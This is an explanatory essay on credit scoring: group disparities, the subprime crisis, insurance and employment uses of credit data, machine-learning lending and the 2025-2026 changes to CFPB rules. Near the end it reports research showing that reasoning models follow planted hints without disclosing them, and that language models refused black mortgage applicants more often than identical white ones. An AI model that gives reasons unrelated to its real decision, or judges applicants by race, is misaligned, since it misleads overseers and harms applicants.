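A score is equally well calibrated for two groups if people with the same score default at the same rate in both. A lender using such a score can still refuse one group more often. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and more of one group fall below the cut-off. In both groups, 10% of those above the cut-off would default, and 30% of those below it. These default rates are invented, but the shares below the cut-off are close to the Federal Reserve Board's figures for white and black people in the lowest two tenths of scores.

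| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 840 | 470 |
| Accepted and default | 84 | 47 |
| Refused | 160 | 530 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 112 | 371 |

The lender refuses over three times as many people from group B as from group A, even though the score means the same thing for both groups. It also turns away 47% of the 794 people in group B who would have repaid, compared with 13% of the 868 in group A.

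The lender can therefore say that it treats everyone with the same risk alike, while a reliable borrower from group B can reply that, under the same score, she is far more likely to be refused than an equally reliable borrower from group A.

To refuse only 160 people from group B, the lender would have to accept another 370 who scored below the cut-off, and 111 of those 370 would default. The lender would also need a separate cut-off for each group. Bill Fair suggested this kind of open preference in 1979, but equal credit law rules it out for race and sex.

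### What a thin file hides

Scores can also be less informative for some groups. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied the American mortgage market. According to Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit*, they had anonymised credit records for 50 million people and marketing data that identified borrowers by income, race and ethnicity. To estimate whether refused mortgage applicants would have defaulted, they looked at how those people had kept up with other debts, such as car loans.

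One study found that credit scores predicted default less accurately for minority and low-income borrowers. The main cause was thin files, which contain few accounts or a short credit history. Changing the formula would do little to fix this, because a new formula can't supply the missing information.

Suppose 100 people have files so thin that the lender cannot tell them apart. Ninety would repay, so the lender puts each one's odds of repaying at 9 to 1. If its cut-off is 19 to 1, it refuses everybody. With longer records, it might have seen that 60 had odds of 29 to 1 and the other 40 only 4 to 1, and accepted the 60. The estimate of 9 to 1 was correct on average, but because of it, 58 people who would have repaid missed out on loans they might have got with longer records.

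Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half the gap in mortgage approvals for disadvantaged groups. Their estimate relies on a model of how lenders would respond. It also uses car loans as a guide to mortgages, which may be misleading because someone who needs a car to get to work may pay for it before anything else. Federal Reserve Board staff found less of a problem with thin files. Their model separated good payers from bad almost as well among people with one or two accounts as in the whole sample. But it predicted trouble on any debt, not just mortgages, and it excluded people whose records were too sparse to score.

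### What loan officers added

Someone still has to act on a score, and that person may be biased. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), who worked in the Federal Reserve System, examined this in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* Their confidential mortgage data included the recommendations of automated underwriting programs, which did not take race into account, so they could separate the program's recommendation from the lender's decision.

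The programs approved minority applicants less often because these applicants tended to have lower scores and borrow more relative to what they had. These differences in risk explained most of the gap in refusals. Lenders still refused minority applicants 1 to 2 percentage points more often than similar white applicants. At least part of this remaining gap came from risk factors that lenders could see but the researchers could not.

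Other researchers blame loan officers for more of the gap. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* describes a study that found lenders who dealt with people face to face rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, but found no such difference among algorithmic lenders. The researchers estimated that discrimination by loan officers kept between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applicants from getting a loan from 2009 to 2015. The true number is lower if lenders saw risks missing from these data, as Bhutta and colleagues found in theirs.

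Either way, automating the decision removes only the part of the gap that loan officers cause. Most of the gap is already present in applicants' scores and finances. This may be why scoring did less for equal access than its sellers suggested. Federal Reserve Board staff examined household surveys and found that borrowing spread among nearly all groups between 1983 and 2004, but the differences between groups mostly changed little or even widened.

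### What failed in the subprime crisis

Defaults on subprime mortgages rose sharply at the end of 2006, and major subprime lenders soon went bankrupt. The Federal Reserve Board published its report in August 2007, as the trouble spread. The Board's staff warned that they had measured repayment in a fairly good economy and that borrowers might repay less reliably in a worse one.

Before the crisis, the British credit-scoring specialist Lyn Thomas had explained in *Consumer Credit Modelling* that scorecards treat creditworthiness as fixed over time. Analysts usually built them, Thomas wrote, from data on people who had applied more than two years earlier. The estimated chance of default did not have to be accurate as long as the score ranked applicants correctly, because lenders set their cut-offs by other means.

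That was tolerable for a lender that kept its own loans, watched its losses and could raise its cut-off. It was dangerous for investors in mortgage securities, who needed to know how many loans in a pool would fail and whether they would fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 borrowers has a 6% chance of default. If they default independently of one another, the number of defaults will almost always be between 40 and 80, so an investor protected against the first 100 looks very safe. But if house prices fall everywhere and the risk triples for everyone, about 180 borrowers will default, even though the scores may still rank them perfectly.

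Thomas reported that the industry had no consistent, objective way to price a bundle of consumer loans. It also had no model of its own for how such loans default together, so bank regulators had borrowed one from corporate lending and chosen the correlations arbitrarily.

Foote, Loewenstein and Willen explain in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* that automated programs allowed borrowers more debt relative to income than human underwriters had, because that ratio added little to the statistical models' predictions. In *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (2025), Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that adopting Loan Prospector increased lending at high loan-to-income ratios by around 18%, and that automated underwriting raised house prices substantially.

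Their evidence from the 1990s shows how a lending model can alter the conditions it was built on, though that evidence alone cannot explain the later crash. While house prices rise, a borrower who can't keep up with payments may sell the house or refinance, and the lender's records show a loan repaid in full. Analysts who build the next model from those records will underestimate how many borrowers default when prices fall.

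Cut-offs caused another problem. Lenders found it easier to sell loans to investors if the borrower scored at least 620. Jansen and colleagues cite research by Keys and others that found a surge of loans just above that score, with higher default rates. Scores were supposed to make lending more disciplined, but lenders came to treat 620 as a target, and they had less reason to check borrowers carefully once they could sell the loans.

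Even so, the crisis did little to displace scoring. Poon observes that most commentary blamed greedy investors, unscrupulous lenders, naive borrowers and negligent regulators. These explanations largely left out the score. Some of the trade press did ask about it, and Bank Systems & Technology's *Fannie and Freddie Bailout a Tech Black Box* recalled early fears about the automated programs.

The collapse also strengthened the institutions that had made scores standard. Private buyers of risky mortgages withdrew, and by 2011 over 90% of the market consisted of loans that met Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's standards or that the government insured. The legislators who put scores in refusal notices in 2010 also assumed that lenders would keep using them. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's programs still assessed around two-thirds of new American mortgages in 2023, according to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan.

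### Whether proof came before adoption

Lenders had some evidence for scoring before they adopted it. A firm could try a scorecard on its old files and see whether it ranked past customers correctly. American Banker reported that Freddie Mac had checked its program against loans it bought in 1994. But a test on old files couldn't show how the people a lender refused would have repaid, and companies kept most of their results private. By the end of the 1970s, according to Fishelson-Holstine, 60% of the largest banks and 70% of finance companies were scoring at least one type of credit. By then Congress had held several hearings on scoring, but it had no independent comparison of scorecards and loan officers.

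Mortgage lenders adopted automated underwriting just as quickly. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) reports that automated programs handled about two-thirds of mortgages by 2002. In June of that year, Freddie Mac (2002) announced that its Loan Prospector program had evaluated its 20 millionth loan. Around the same time, Freddie Mac's staff published a comparison of automated and human underwriting based on fewer than 1,000 loans.

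Public evidence on race took even longer to appear. When the Federal Reserve Board's staff got the data, they wanted to compare access to credit before and after scoring, but could not because lenders had been using scores for too long. The randomised experiment on car loans began in 2013, fifty-five years after Fair Isaac installed its first scorecards.

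## Scores in insurance and hiring, and what the public says it accepts

Lenders could at least argue that someone who has paid past debts will probably pay the next one. In the early 1990s, American car insurers began using credit records for a less obvious purpose, to predict which drivers would file claims. Fair Isaac and others built new scores that weigh the contents of a credit file by how well they predict claims instead of missed loan payments. FICO estimates that about 95% of car insurers and 85% of home insurers use such scores where the law allows, according to *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association.

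The scores can greatly affect the price. The Consumer Federation of America (2023), a consumer group, found that drivers with poor credit paid 115% more for car insurance than drivers with excellent credit, and 44% more than those with fair credit. If a driver with excellent credit pays $500 a year, one with fair credit pays about $750 and one with poor credit pays $1,075.

Many drivers found out through notices required by federal credit reporting law. Some saw their premiums double. These individual notices gave drivers a common complaint, as had the reason codes that led to the 1979 redlining bill.

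### Whether prediction is a good enough reason

Kiviat's *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019) traces the dispute using more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings, mainly from hearings and regulators' meetings. Congress held five hearings, and states carried out at least 17 full investigations. These records show which arguments people thought would persuade others, but are weaker evidence of their private motives.

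Insurers relied on the principle of actuarial fairness, which holds that a price is fair if it matches what the customer is likely to cost. Most states had written this principle into their insurance laws. Regulators at first doubted that credit scores predicted claims at all, and the companies would not show them the formulas. Within a few years, statistical studies and visits to the companies had convinced most regulators that the scores did. Illinois's regulator, McRaith (2010), told Congress that substantial evidence supported the link.

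The insurers thought this should settle the matter, but regulators and legislators kept asking why the scores worked. At a Florida hearing in 2009, the actuary Michael Miller objected that no factor in insurance could pass a test of causation. Past accidents do not cause future accidents, he pointed out, yet insurers charge for them. This would have been a good answer to a demand for proof of a cause, but according to Kiviat, most regulators wanted only a plausible account of the connection, so that they could judge whether a driver deserved to pay more.

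The industry argued that responsible people both pay their bills and drive carefully. One insurance executive told a Michigan hearing in 2002 that people who don't repay their debts are probably the same people who run red lights. Jay Bradford, the insurance commissioner of Arkansas, instead said that people with little money file more claims because they can't pay for repairs themselves.

Suppose two drivers each do $600 of damage to their own cars. One has a deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays) of $1,000, so she has nothing to claim. The other has a deductible of $250 and claims the remaining $350. The insurer records only one claim, although the damage was the same. Deductibles cannot be the whole explanation, because insurers already charge more for a low one. But even with a $250 deductible, a driver with savings might pay for the repair herself to keep her future premiums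 down.

Extra claims cost an insurer the same whether they result from irresponsibility or a low income, so it has the same reason to charge for them. But Kiviat finds that while lawmakers were generally willing to let insurers charge more for irresponsibility, many were unwilling to let them charge more for a low income. Lawmakers had little evidence on how much each contributed to claims. When Representative Al Green pressed witnesses in 2010 on whether the scores predicted accidents, as opposed to claims, one said he had seen no study showing that they did.

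Legislators also objected when a score penalised behaviour they admired. David Woodward, a Michigan state representative, said his grandparents had paid cash for everything and would now pay more for insurance because they had so little credit history. Georgia's insurance commissioner asked why a blank in the file should count against a driver when the lender had failed to report the balance.

Fair Isaac tried to defend the score as a record of conduct even in such cases. During the 2008 financial crisis, some lenders cut their customers' credit limits, which lowered customers' scores because their existing balances now made up a larger share of what they could borrow. The company's head of insurance scores replied that cardholders could still control their balances. That was true of people with money to spare, but it also made borrowers responsible for responding to a bank's decision.

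### Exceptions for illness, divorce and job loss

The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers, wrote a compromise model law that 29 states adopted in whole or in part, by Kiviat's count. The law lets insurers use credit scores but requires them to make exceptions for people whose credit has suffered because of events such as serious illness, divorce, identity theft, military deployment overseas, the loss of a job for three months or more, or the death of a spouse, child or parent.

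The list covers more than bad luck. People choose to join the army, and at least some choose to divorce. Kiviat concludes that lawmakers wanted to excuse choices they considered justified as well as events nobody could control.

Under the Michigan Legislature's *The Insurance Code of 1956* (1956), as amended in 2012, a driver who fell behind on her debts during an illness must request an exception in writing. The insurer can require her to make the request within 60 days of her application or renewal, provide documents, and show that the illness directly affected her credit. It must tell her its decision within 30 days of receiving enough evidence. She therefore has a chance, which Cherry never had at Amoco, to explain why the usual inference is wrong in her case.

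But she has to know about the exception and be able to document the event. A family that misses payments because it has never had savings may have no single event to report. Michigan also covers predatory lending that leads to foreclosure, and Kiviat found only one state that included it.

The compromise did little about race. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission found that over a quarter of African Americans had insurance scores in the lowest tenth, and only 3% had scores in the highest tenth. The model law's July 2025 text (NCOIL, 2025) bars insurers from calculating a score from income, gender, address, ethnic group, religion, marital status or nationality. Insurers had already told regulators that they did not collect data on race or income for their scores, so banning the use of those two changed very little.

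The model law also prohibits insurers from refusing or cancelling a policy "solely" because of credit information. Bankers had tried and failed to get that word into the equal credit law. It allows an insurer to let the credit score be the deciding factor, as long as the insurer also considers something else, such as a driving record.

### Which states ban or limit the practice

Bans are rare because they raise some people's premiums. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have good credit and pay $500, and the other half pay $1,075. If a ban made the insurer charge everyone the same, it would have to charge $787.50 to collect as much money, and the customers with good credit would pay over 50% more. In 2006, polls suggested that Oregon's voters would approve a ban. The industry spent $5 million on a campaign warning people with good scores that they would have to subsidise people with bad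 ones, and the campaign turned opinion against the ban.

The table shows the strictest rules, drawn from PropertyCasualty360's *Cities where residents have the worst credit* (2026), Insurance Business' *Iowa bill targets 140% credit-score penalty in auto insurance rates*, the Michigan code and NAIC's *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025).

| State | Rule |
|---|---|
| California, Massachusetts | No use of credit history in car or home insurance |
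| Hawaii | No use in car insurance |
| Maryland | No use in home insurance; car insurers may use it to set a first price but not to cancel a policy |
| Oregon | Limits similar to Maryland's for car insurance |
| Utah | Car insurers may use it only to give discounts |
| Michigan | No refusing, cancelling or declining to renew a car or home policy because of credit; no use of a "credit score" to set car insurance rates |
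| Idaho | The price for the worst credit may be at most twice the price for the best, if all else is equal |

Idaho's cap would lower the $1,075 premium in the earlier example only to $1,000. Most other states have the milder limits of the model law.

Published lists of bans differ, partly because their compilers count different things. In January 2024 NAIC named eight states, including Oregon, Utah and Nevada. Insurance Business counts Michigan's law as a ban, but the state's code defines a "credit score", a number from 300 to 850 that measures credit risk, separately from an "insurance score", which predicts claims. The ban on using a score to set car insurance rates mentions only the credit score. As BridgeDetroit points out, Michigan has not banned insurers from using aspects of a person's credit history to set rates.

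Washington's insurance commissioner tried to ban the practice for three years, but the courts ruled that he had exceeded his powers. In April 2026 PropertyCasualty360 reported bills to ban it in Iowa, New York, Oklahoma and Pennsylvania. That August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other senators wrote to six insurers to challenge the practice (Finkelstein 2026: *Insurers under fire for using credit scores to set rates*). Credit-based insurance scores are in routine use, but insurers still have to defend them after more than thirty years.

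### Employers and credit reports

Credit bureaus have sold files to employers for over a century. An employer needs the applicant's written permission and usually gets a version of the credit report without a score, so someone at the company has to decide what a late payment or an unpaid debt means for the job, much as credit managers once did for a loan.

Kiviat has studied how employers make this judgment, and links it to research on loan officers who look for reasons behind a low score. An applicant may get to explain that her debts came from a divorce, but another manager might hold the same story against her. With no score or cut-off, there is little to check the decision against.

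The evidence that credit reports predict conduct at work is much weaker than the evidence that they predict insurance claims. In 2010 a TransUnion official told Oregon legislators that the company had no research showing a statistical link between credit reports and job performance or fraud. California, Illinois and Washington are among the states that restrict employers' use of credit reports, with exceptions for certain jobs, including some that involve handling money.

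Many people find it plausible that a cashier with heavy debts might be tempted to steal, but employers had little data to support the idea. Insurers did have data to support their use of scores, but no explanation that lawmakers could agree on.

### How one setback costs a person several times

Rona-Tas calls these uses of credit data "off-label", the term for prescribing a drug to treat something regulators have not approved it for. As Kiviat sets out the argument, lenders collect the data to judge loans, but insurers, landlords, utility companies and employers then use it for their own decisions. Someone who falls behind on a loan is at a disadvantage with all of them, and any mistake in the file carries over into their decisions too.

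Suppose a woman loses her job and misses several payments, and her credit falls from excellent to poor. Her car insurance rises from $500 to $1,075. The interest rate on a $2,000 debt rises from 12.5% to 20%, which costs her another $150 a year. A new landlord wants an extra $1,200 as a deposit. She needs an additional $1,925 in the first year while she is out of work, although she may get the deposit back. If an employer then rejects her because of the missed payments, she will find it harder to catch up. *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles* describes this as a loop in which a bad report raises a person's expenses and makes it harder to earn the money to cover them.

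Each company can reply that it charges only for its own risk. Even if they are all right, none of them has considered the total, and nobody has decided that $1,925 is a reasonable consequence of losing a job. Regulators usually deal with one industry at a time, so they may not consider the total either.

The comparison with drugs fits hiring much better than insurance. Insurers rebuilt the scores to predict claims and had to satisfy regulators that they worked, which is more like testing a drug for a second disease. Fair Isaac has also taken its methods well beyond debt, launching a score that used facts such as whether patients owned a car to predict whether they would take their medicine.

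Customers who get an error in their credit file corrected do not always get back everything they overpaid. In Michigan, an insurer that learns of the correction has 30 days to reassess the customer, but it has to refund at most the last 12 months of overpayments. A driver who overpaid by $575 a year for three years would get back $575 of the $1,725.

### Which data people think fair

*Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat 2021) provides the fullest evidence on what ordinary people consider fair. YouGov surveyed 1,095 American adults for the study in February 2019 and weighted the results to match the national population. Respondents read that a car insurer wanted to predict claims, that a lender wanted to predict late repayment, and that both had found each of 16 kinds of data useful for doing so. They then rated how fair it was for each company to use each kind, on a five-point scale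 from "very unfair" to "very fair".

| Data | Fair for a lender to use | Fair for a car insurer to use |
|---|---|---|
| Credit report or score | 68% | 36% |
| Speeding tickets | 33% | 75% |
| How sharply a person brakes, turns and accelerates | Not asked | 50% |

The percentages combine "somewhat fair" and "very fair". Most people thought it fair for a lender to use someone's credit record, but only about a third thought it fair for an insurer to use the same record. About three-quarters thought it fair for a lender to look at rent payments, and about as many thought it unfair to consider race.

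Where respondents explained their answers, their most common reason for calling data fair was a connection they could understand, such as that someone who pays one bill on time will probably pay another. Far fewer relied on the statistics, although the survey had told them that every kind of data worked. People who called data unfair often said that it lumped together different kinds of people. One wrote of late-night driving, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer."

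Fair Isaac's sample scorecard from 1977 gave points for years at an address. When the survey asked about a similar measure, the number of addresses someone had lived at in the past five years, 36% of respondents said it was fair for a lender to count this and 37% said it was unfair, a difference within the margin of error. The switch to repayment records therefore probably made credit scoring easier to approve of, whatever lenders' reasons for it. Without answers to the same questions from the 1970s, nobody can say how much opinion changed.

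The 68% is good evidence that people approve of something narrower than credit scoring as lenders practise it. Respondents judged whether a kind of data was fair to use, not whether a computer should make the decision or whether the resulting interest rates were reasonable. They were told that the data worked, which probably made them more favourable, but not how the results differed by race.

A score based on a wider range of data got a much worse reception. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked 4,594 American adults about an automated "personal finance score" that would use many kinds of consumer data, beyond people's finances, to help businesses decide whom to offer loans and other services, and 68% thought this unacceptable. The two surveys used different questions, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the pattern fits Kiviat's results. Her respondents rated web browsing, social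 media and grocery purchases among the least fair data to use, about as low as race and sex.

The evidence suggests that the public at most tolerates insurers' use of credit records. Only 36% thought it fair for car insurers to use them, yet most American drivers are legally required to have insurance and few states ban the practice. The NAIC also notes that many consumers do not know that insurers use credit information, so those consumers have not even agreed to tolerate it.

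### What makes people trust an automated decision

*Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion* (Gsenger and Strle, 2021) reviewed research on trust in automated decisions and tried to apply it to credit scoring, but found little research on lending itself. In one study, participants trusted people and algorithms equally with mechanical tasks, but trusted algorithms less with tasks that seemed to need human judgment, such as scheduling staff. Lending could count as either kind of task, because it includes both adding up late payments and deciding whether an illness excuses them.

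Another experiment tested what persuades people to rely on an algorithm when they have money at stake. Participants earned $5 for each maze they solved within a minute and could pay $2 for an algorithm's help. The experimenters told some participants nothing about the algorithm, told others that it was 75% accurate, and told the rest that either 54% or 70% of people used it. Participants were most likely to use the algorithm when they heard that other people did, although they performed worst with its help.

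If borrowers and lenders behave like the players in the maze game, a scoring system could win trust simply by becoming common. That would fit the history of credit scoring, which most large lenders had adopted before anyone published a good comparison with loan officers. But a maze game is weak evidence about mortgages. The players could also turn the algorithm down without penalty, whereas a borrower who objects to scoring may have no other way to get a loan.

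Surveys about imagined companies have a different weakness, because the answers have no consequences for the people giving them. Someone can call it unfair for insurers to use credit scores without thinking about who would pay more if insurers stopped. Oregon's voters had to think about that in 2006, when a proposed ban on the practice lost its lead after insurers told people with good scores that their premiums would rise.

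## Machine learning in lending and the laws that govern it (2015–2026)

The scorecards that Congress argued about in the 1970s used about a dozen facts. From the mid-2010s, some American lenders replaced them with machine-learning models, which can use hundreds or thousands. The builder of a scorecard chooses the questions and calculates the points for each answer. In machine learning, the builder supplies past loan records and a general procedure, which a computer follows to search the records for combinations of facts associated with default.

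### From a dozen facts to thousands

Combinations matter because one fact can change the meaning of another, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose past borrowers defaulted at these rates:

| | Has savings | Has no savings |
|---|---|---|
| Same job for years | 2% | 4% |
| New job | 2% | 12% |

A new job made no difference to the default rate among people with savings, but tripled it among people without any. An ordinary scorecard deducts the same number of points for a new job from every applicant, so it would score people with savings too low and people without them too high. A decision tree avoids this by splitting applicants by savings first, then splitting only those without savings by whether their job is new. Gradient boosting, a widely used method, adds together hundreds of small trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

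Fair Isaac had already handled some interactions by dividing files among several scorecards, but its analysts had to choose the divisions, and a computer can try far more. A thousand facts make 499,500 pairs, so some pairs will match past defaults by chance. Developers guard against this by testing a model on loans they kept out of the training data. This test doesn't correct selection bias, because those loans also exclude the people a lender refused.

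Lenders can also retrain these models on new loans every few months, which makes them harder to supervise. Upstart, a California company that arranges personal loans, described its model to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the financial crisis and which now writes Regulation B. In 2017 the bureau gave Upstart a "no-action letter", a formal statement that it did not intend to take enforcement action. In return, Kumar and colleagues report, Upstart had to update the bureau on how it approved loans and whom it approved. In 2022 Upstart asked the bureau to end the arrangement because it wanted to add many new variables to its model without waiting for officials to review them.

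### The return of personal data

Upstart's model also used applicants' education. Bureau scores no longer included facts of this kind, which lenders now call alternative data. The term covers anything outside the usual credit file, such as bank transactions, rent, phone use and online behaviour.

Some of this data records conduct at least as directly as a credit file does. Bank transactions show whether someone regularly runs out of money before payday. Other data mostly records social position. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied over 250,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that let customers pay after delivery. Customers who ordered from an Android phone were almost twice as likely to default as those using an iPhone. Owning an iPhone is probably a sign of having some money, but it isn't a record of paying debts.

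The use of education data caused the most trouble. For *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested loan quotes on Upstart's website for invented applicants who differed only in their college. A graduate of Howard, a historically black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. A handful of invented applicants cannot show how the model treated borrowers in general, but the group was making the same complaint Cherry had made against Amoco, that the lender judged applicants by the people around them.

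Lenders have also returned to using employment and housing, which were on the application forms of the 1950s. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A refused applicant's rights also depend on how the lender obtained a rent record. If it came in a consumer report, the lender has to name the company that supplied the report. The Fair Credit Reporting Act left a similar gap for scorecards in 1970.

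### Accuracy, and who gains from it

The furniture shop's data gives a rough idea of how useful alternative data is. The credit bureau's score ranked a randomly chosen customer who paid above a randomly chosen customer who defaulted 68.3% of the time, where a useless score would do so 50% of the time and a perfect one 100%. About ten simple facts about the customer's device and behaviour on the website gave 69.6%, and combining them with the bureau's score gave 73.6%. The combination was better because the two kinds of data contained different information. These were small purchases from one shop, and a mortgage lender might not see the same gain.

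Upstart reported larger benefits. In 2019 the CFPB published the company's comparison of its model with a traditional one. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, at average interest rates 16% lower, and acceptances rose in every racial and ethnic group tested. According to Kumar and colleagues, advocacy groups objected that the bureau had not tried to replicate the company's fair-lending analysis.

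A more accurate model can widen the gap between groups. Suppose an old score gives 200 people a 6% chance of default, and a more accurate model separates them into 100 with a 3% chance and 100 with a 9% chance. The higher-risk 100 now pay more or are refused, although nothing about them has changed. If most of them belong to one racial group, the more accurate model leaves that group worse off.

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in American mortgages. In *Predictably Unequal?* they predicted default with a conventional model and with machine learning, and compared each borrower's results. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In a simulated market, it increased the differences in interest rates both between and within groups.

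The result could have come from triangulation, the researchers' term for inferring race from a combination of permitted facts, or from a closer fit to the ordinary relation between finances and default. The researchers attribute it mainly to the closer fit. If they are right, removing proxies would leave most of the gap in place. The loans they studied had all passed a lender's screening and dated from before lenders used such models widely, so the study estimates what machine learning would do but cannot measure what it has done since.

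Blattner and Nelson's work on thin files implies that people with short credit histories stand to gain more from added data than from a more sophisticated model. The data that would help them most is also the hardest to defend to the public.

### Language models that read applications

Banks have begun to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on the written parts of a loan file. AI tools now score business borrowers and draft the memos that loan committees read, often at banks that have not updated their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Language models can easily process remarks about character, which the first computerised bureaus left out partly because they were awkward to store.

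Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) tested large language models in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They built applications from real mortgage data, varied the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked the model for a recommendation. It recommended refusing black applicants more often than otherwise identical white ones. A black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. Adding a simple instruction to avoid bias removed nearly all of the gap in approvals.

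Newer models have replaced those the researchers tested, and no lender could lawfully put an applicant's race in the file. But a model that reads letters and bank statements will come across names, churches and neighbourhoods, which can suggest race. The easy remedy is not entirely reassuring either, because a result that depends so heavily on one sentence of instructions could change again when someone rewrites them.

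### Dividing a refusal among its causes

Lenders that use machine learning still have to tell refused applicants why they were refused. With a scorecard, a lender could find the reasons by subtracting the applicant's points for each item from a reference value. A model made of hundreds of decision trees doesn't assign points to each item, so the lender has to estimate how much each one contributed.

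Many developers use Shapley values, which come from a method for dividing a joint profit fairly among partners. The computer starts with a typical applicant and changes one fact at a time to match the real applicant, noting how each change affects the predicted risk. Because these effects depend on the order of the changes, it averages them over every possible order.

Suppose a typical applicant has a 4% chance of default and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. A woman applies who has had overdrafts and payments returned unpaid, and whose card balance is near its limit. The model treats overdrafts and returned payments as signs of the same problem, so having either or both adds 12 percentage points. The card balance adds 5. Her predicted risk is therefore 4 + 12 + 5 = 21%, and the lender refuses her.

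Whichever comes first in the order, overdrafts or returned payments, accounts for all 12 points, and the other accounts for none. Averaging gives each of them 6. Another reasonable method is to calculate how far her risk would fall if only one fact in her file were different.

| Fact | Shapley value | Fall in risk if only this fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Overdrafts | 6 | 0 |
| Returned payments | 6 | 0 |
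| Card balance near limit | 5 | 5 |

Her main reasons are overdrafts and returned payments by the first method, but her card balance by the second. Removing the overdrafts alone would not lower her risk, because the returned payments would still raise it just as much. Both calculations are correct. The Shapley values divide up the gap between her risk and a typical applicant's, while the second column shows the effect of a single change.

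She can't learn from either list how to get the loan. Paying down the card would lower her risk only to 16%. She has to avoid both overdrafts and returned payments, which would lower it to 9%. A lender could find this out by searching for the smallest set of changes that reverses the decision, but the answer may no longer hold if the lender retrains the model before she applies again.

Language models add a further difficulty, because they can write a fluent reason for any decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into questions and found that the models often changed their answers to follow a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A loan memo from such a model may likewise give a plausible reason that had little to do with the recommendation.

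### What American lenders have to explain

In 2022 the CFPB told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give "the specific and accurate reasons" for a refusal, as reported in ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). Regulation B has offered lenders a checklist of sample reasons since the 1970s. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the bureau added that lenders could not tick the nearest item on that list if it did not accurately describe why the algorithm had refused someone.

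The industry disputed this. In *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) argued that the second circular conflicted with the law and created uncertainty where there had been none. Their objection had some merit, since lenders had relied on the official form for decades. But the form was made for decisions about income, jobs and debts, and none of its reasons fits a refusal based on where someone shops.

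In May 2025, under a new administration, the bureau withdrew both circulars along with 65 other documents. In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025), the bureau argued that guidance should reduce the burden on companies, that it needed less guidance because it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody was entitled to rely on documents that were not binding. It did not claim that either circular was wrong, and it said the withdrawals were not necessarily final. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new circular of May 2026 that restates the duty to explain, but the description is so close to the 2022 circular that Liput may have confused the two.

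The duty comes from the 1976 amendments and Regulation B, so the withdrawal did not repeal it. A lender that gives a false reason still breaks the law, and the applicant can still sue. But she would first have to discover that the reason was false, and she is less likely to get help from a federal agency.

### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

The CFPB then turned to the effects test, under which a neutral practice can be illegal because of its results. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that an April 2025 executive order had told agencies throughout the government to stop using the test. In November the bureau proposed removing it from Regulation B. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule unchanged in April 2026.

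Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already stopped using the test. It told Congress in its spring report that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). Such evidence is hard to imagine in a machine-learning model trained without race, because the model has no entry for race like the one in Household Finance's old points table.

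The change affects mortgages less than some other loans, because the Fair Housing Act still supports effects-test claims over mortgages. State laws are unaffected. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that most of the impact will be in credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some small business lending. Discrimination is also hardest to detect in these markets, because lenders there generally hold no data on race.

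Machine learning had meanwhile made the last step of the test, finding a less harmful alternative, easier to apply. Building an alternative scorecard took months in 1980, but a lender can now train hundreds of versions of a model in a day and compare them. For example, the most accurate version might rank a payer above a defaulter 80% of the time and accept black applicants at 60% of the white rate, while another ranks them correctly 79.8% of the time and accepts black applicants at 72% of the white rate. The lender would lose very little accuracy by choosing the second, but without the effects test, federal credit law gives it little reason to look for such a version.

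BLDS and SolasAI, two of the plaintiffs in the first lawsuit against the rule, sell services that help lenders find and reduce bias in credit models. They sued in May 2026 together with two advocacy groups. The equal credit law of the 1970s had helped to sell scorecards, and the effects test had created a smaller business of checking them for bias.

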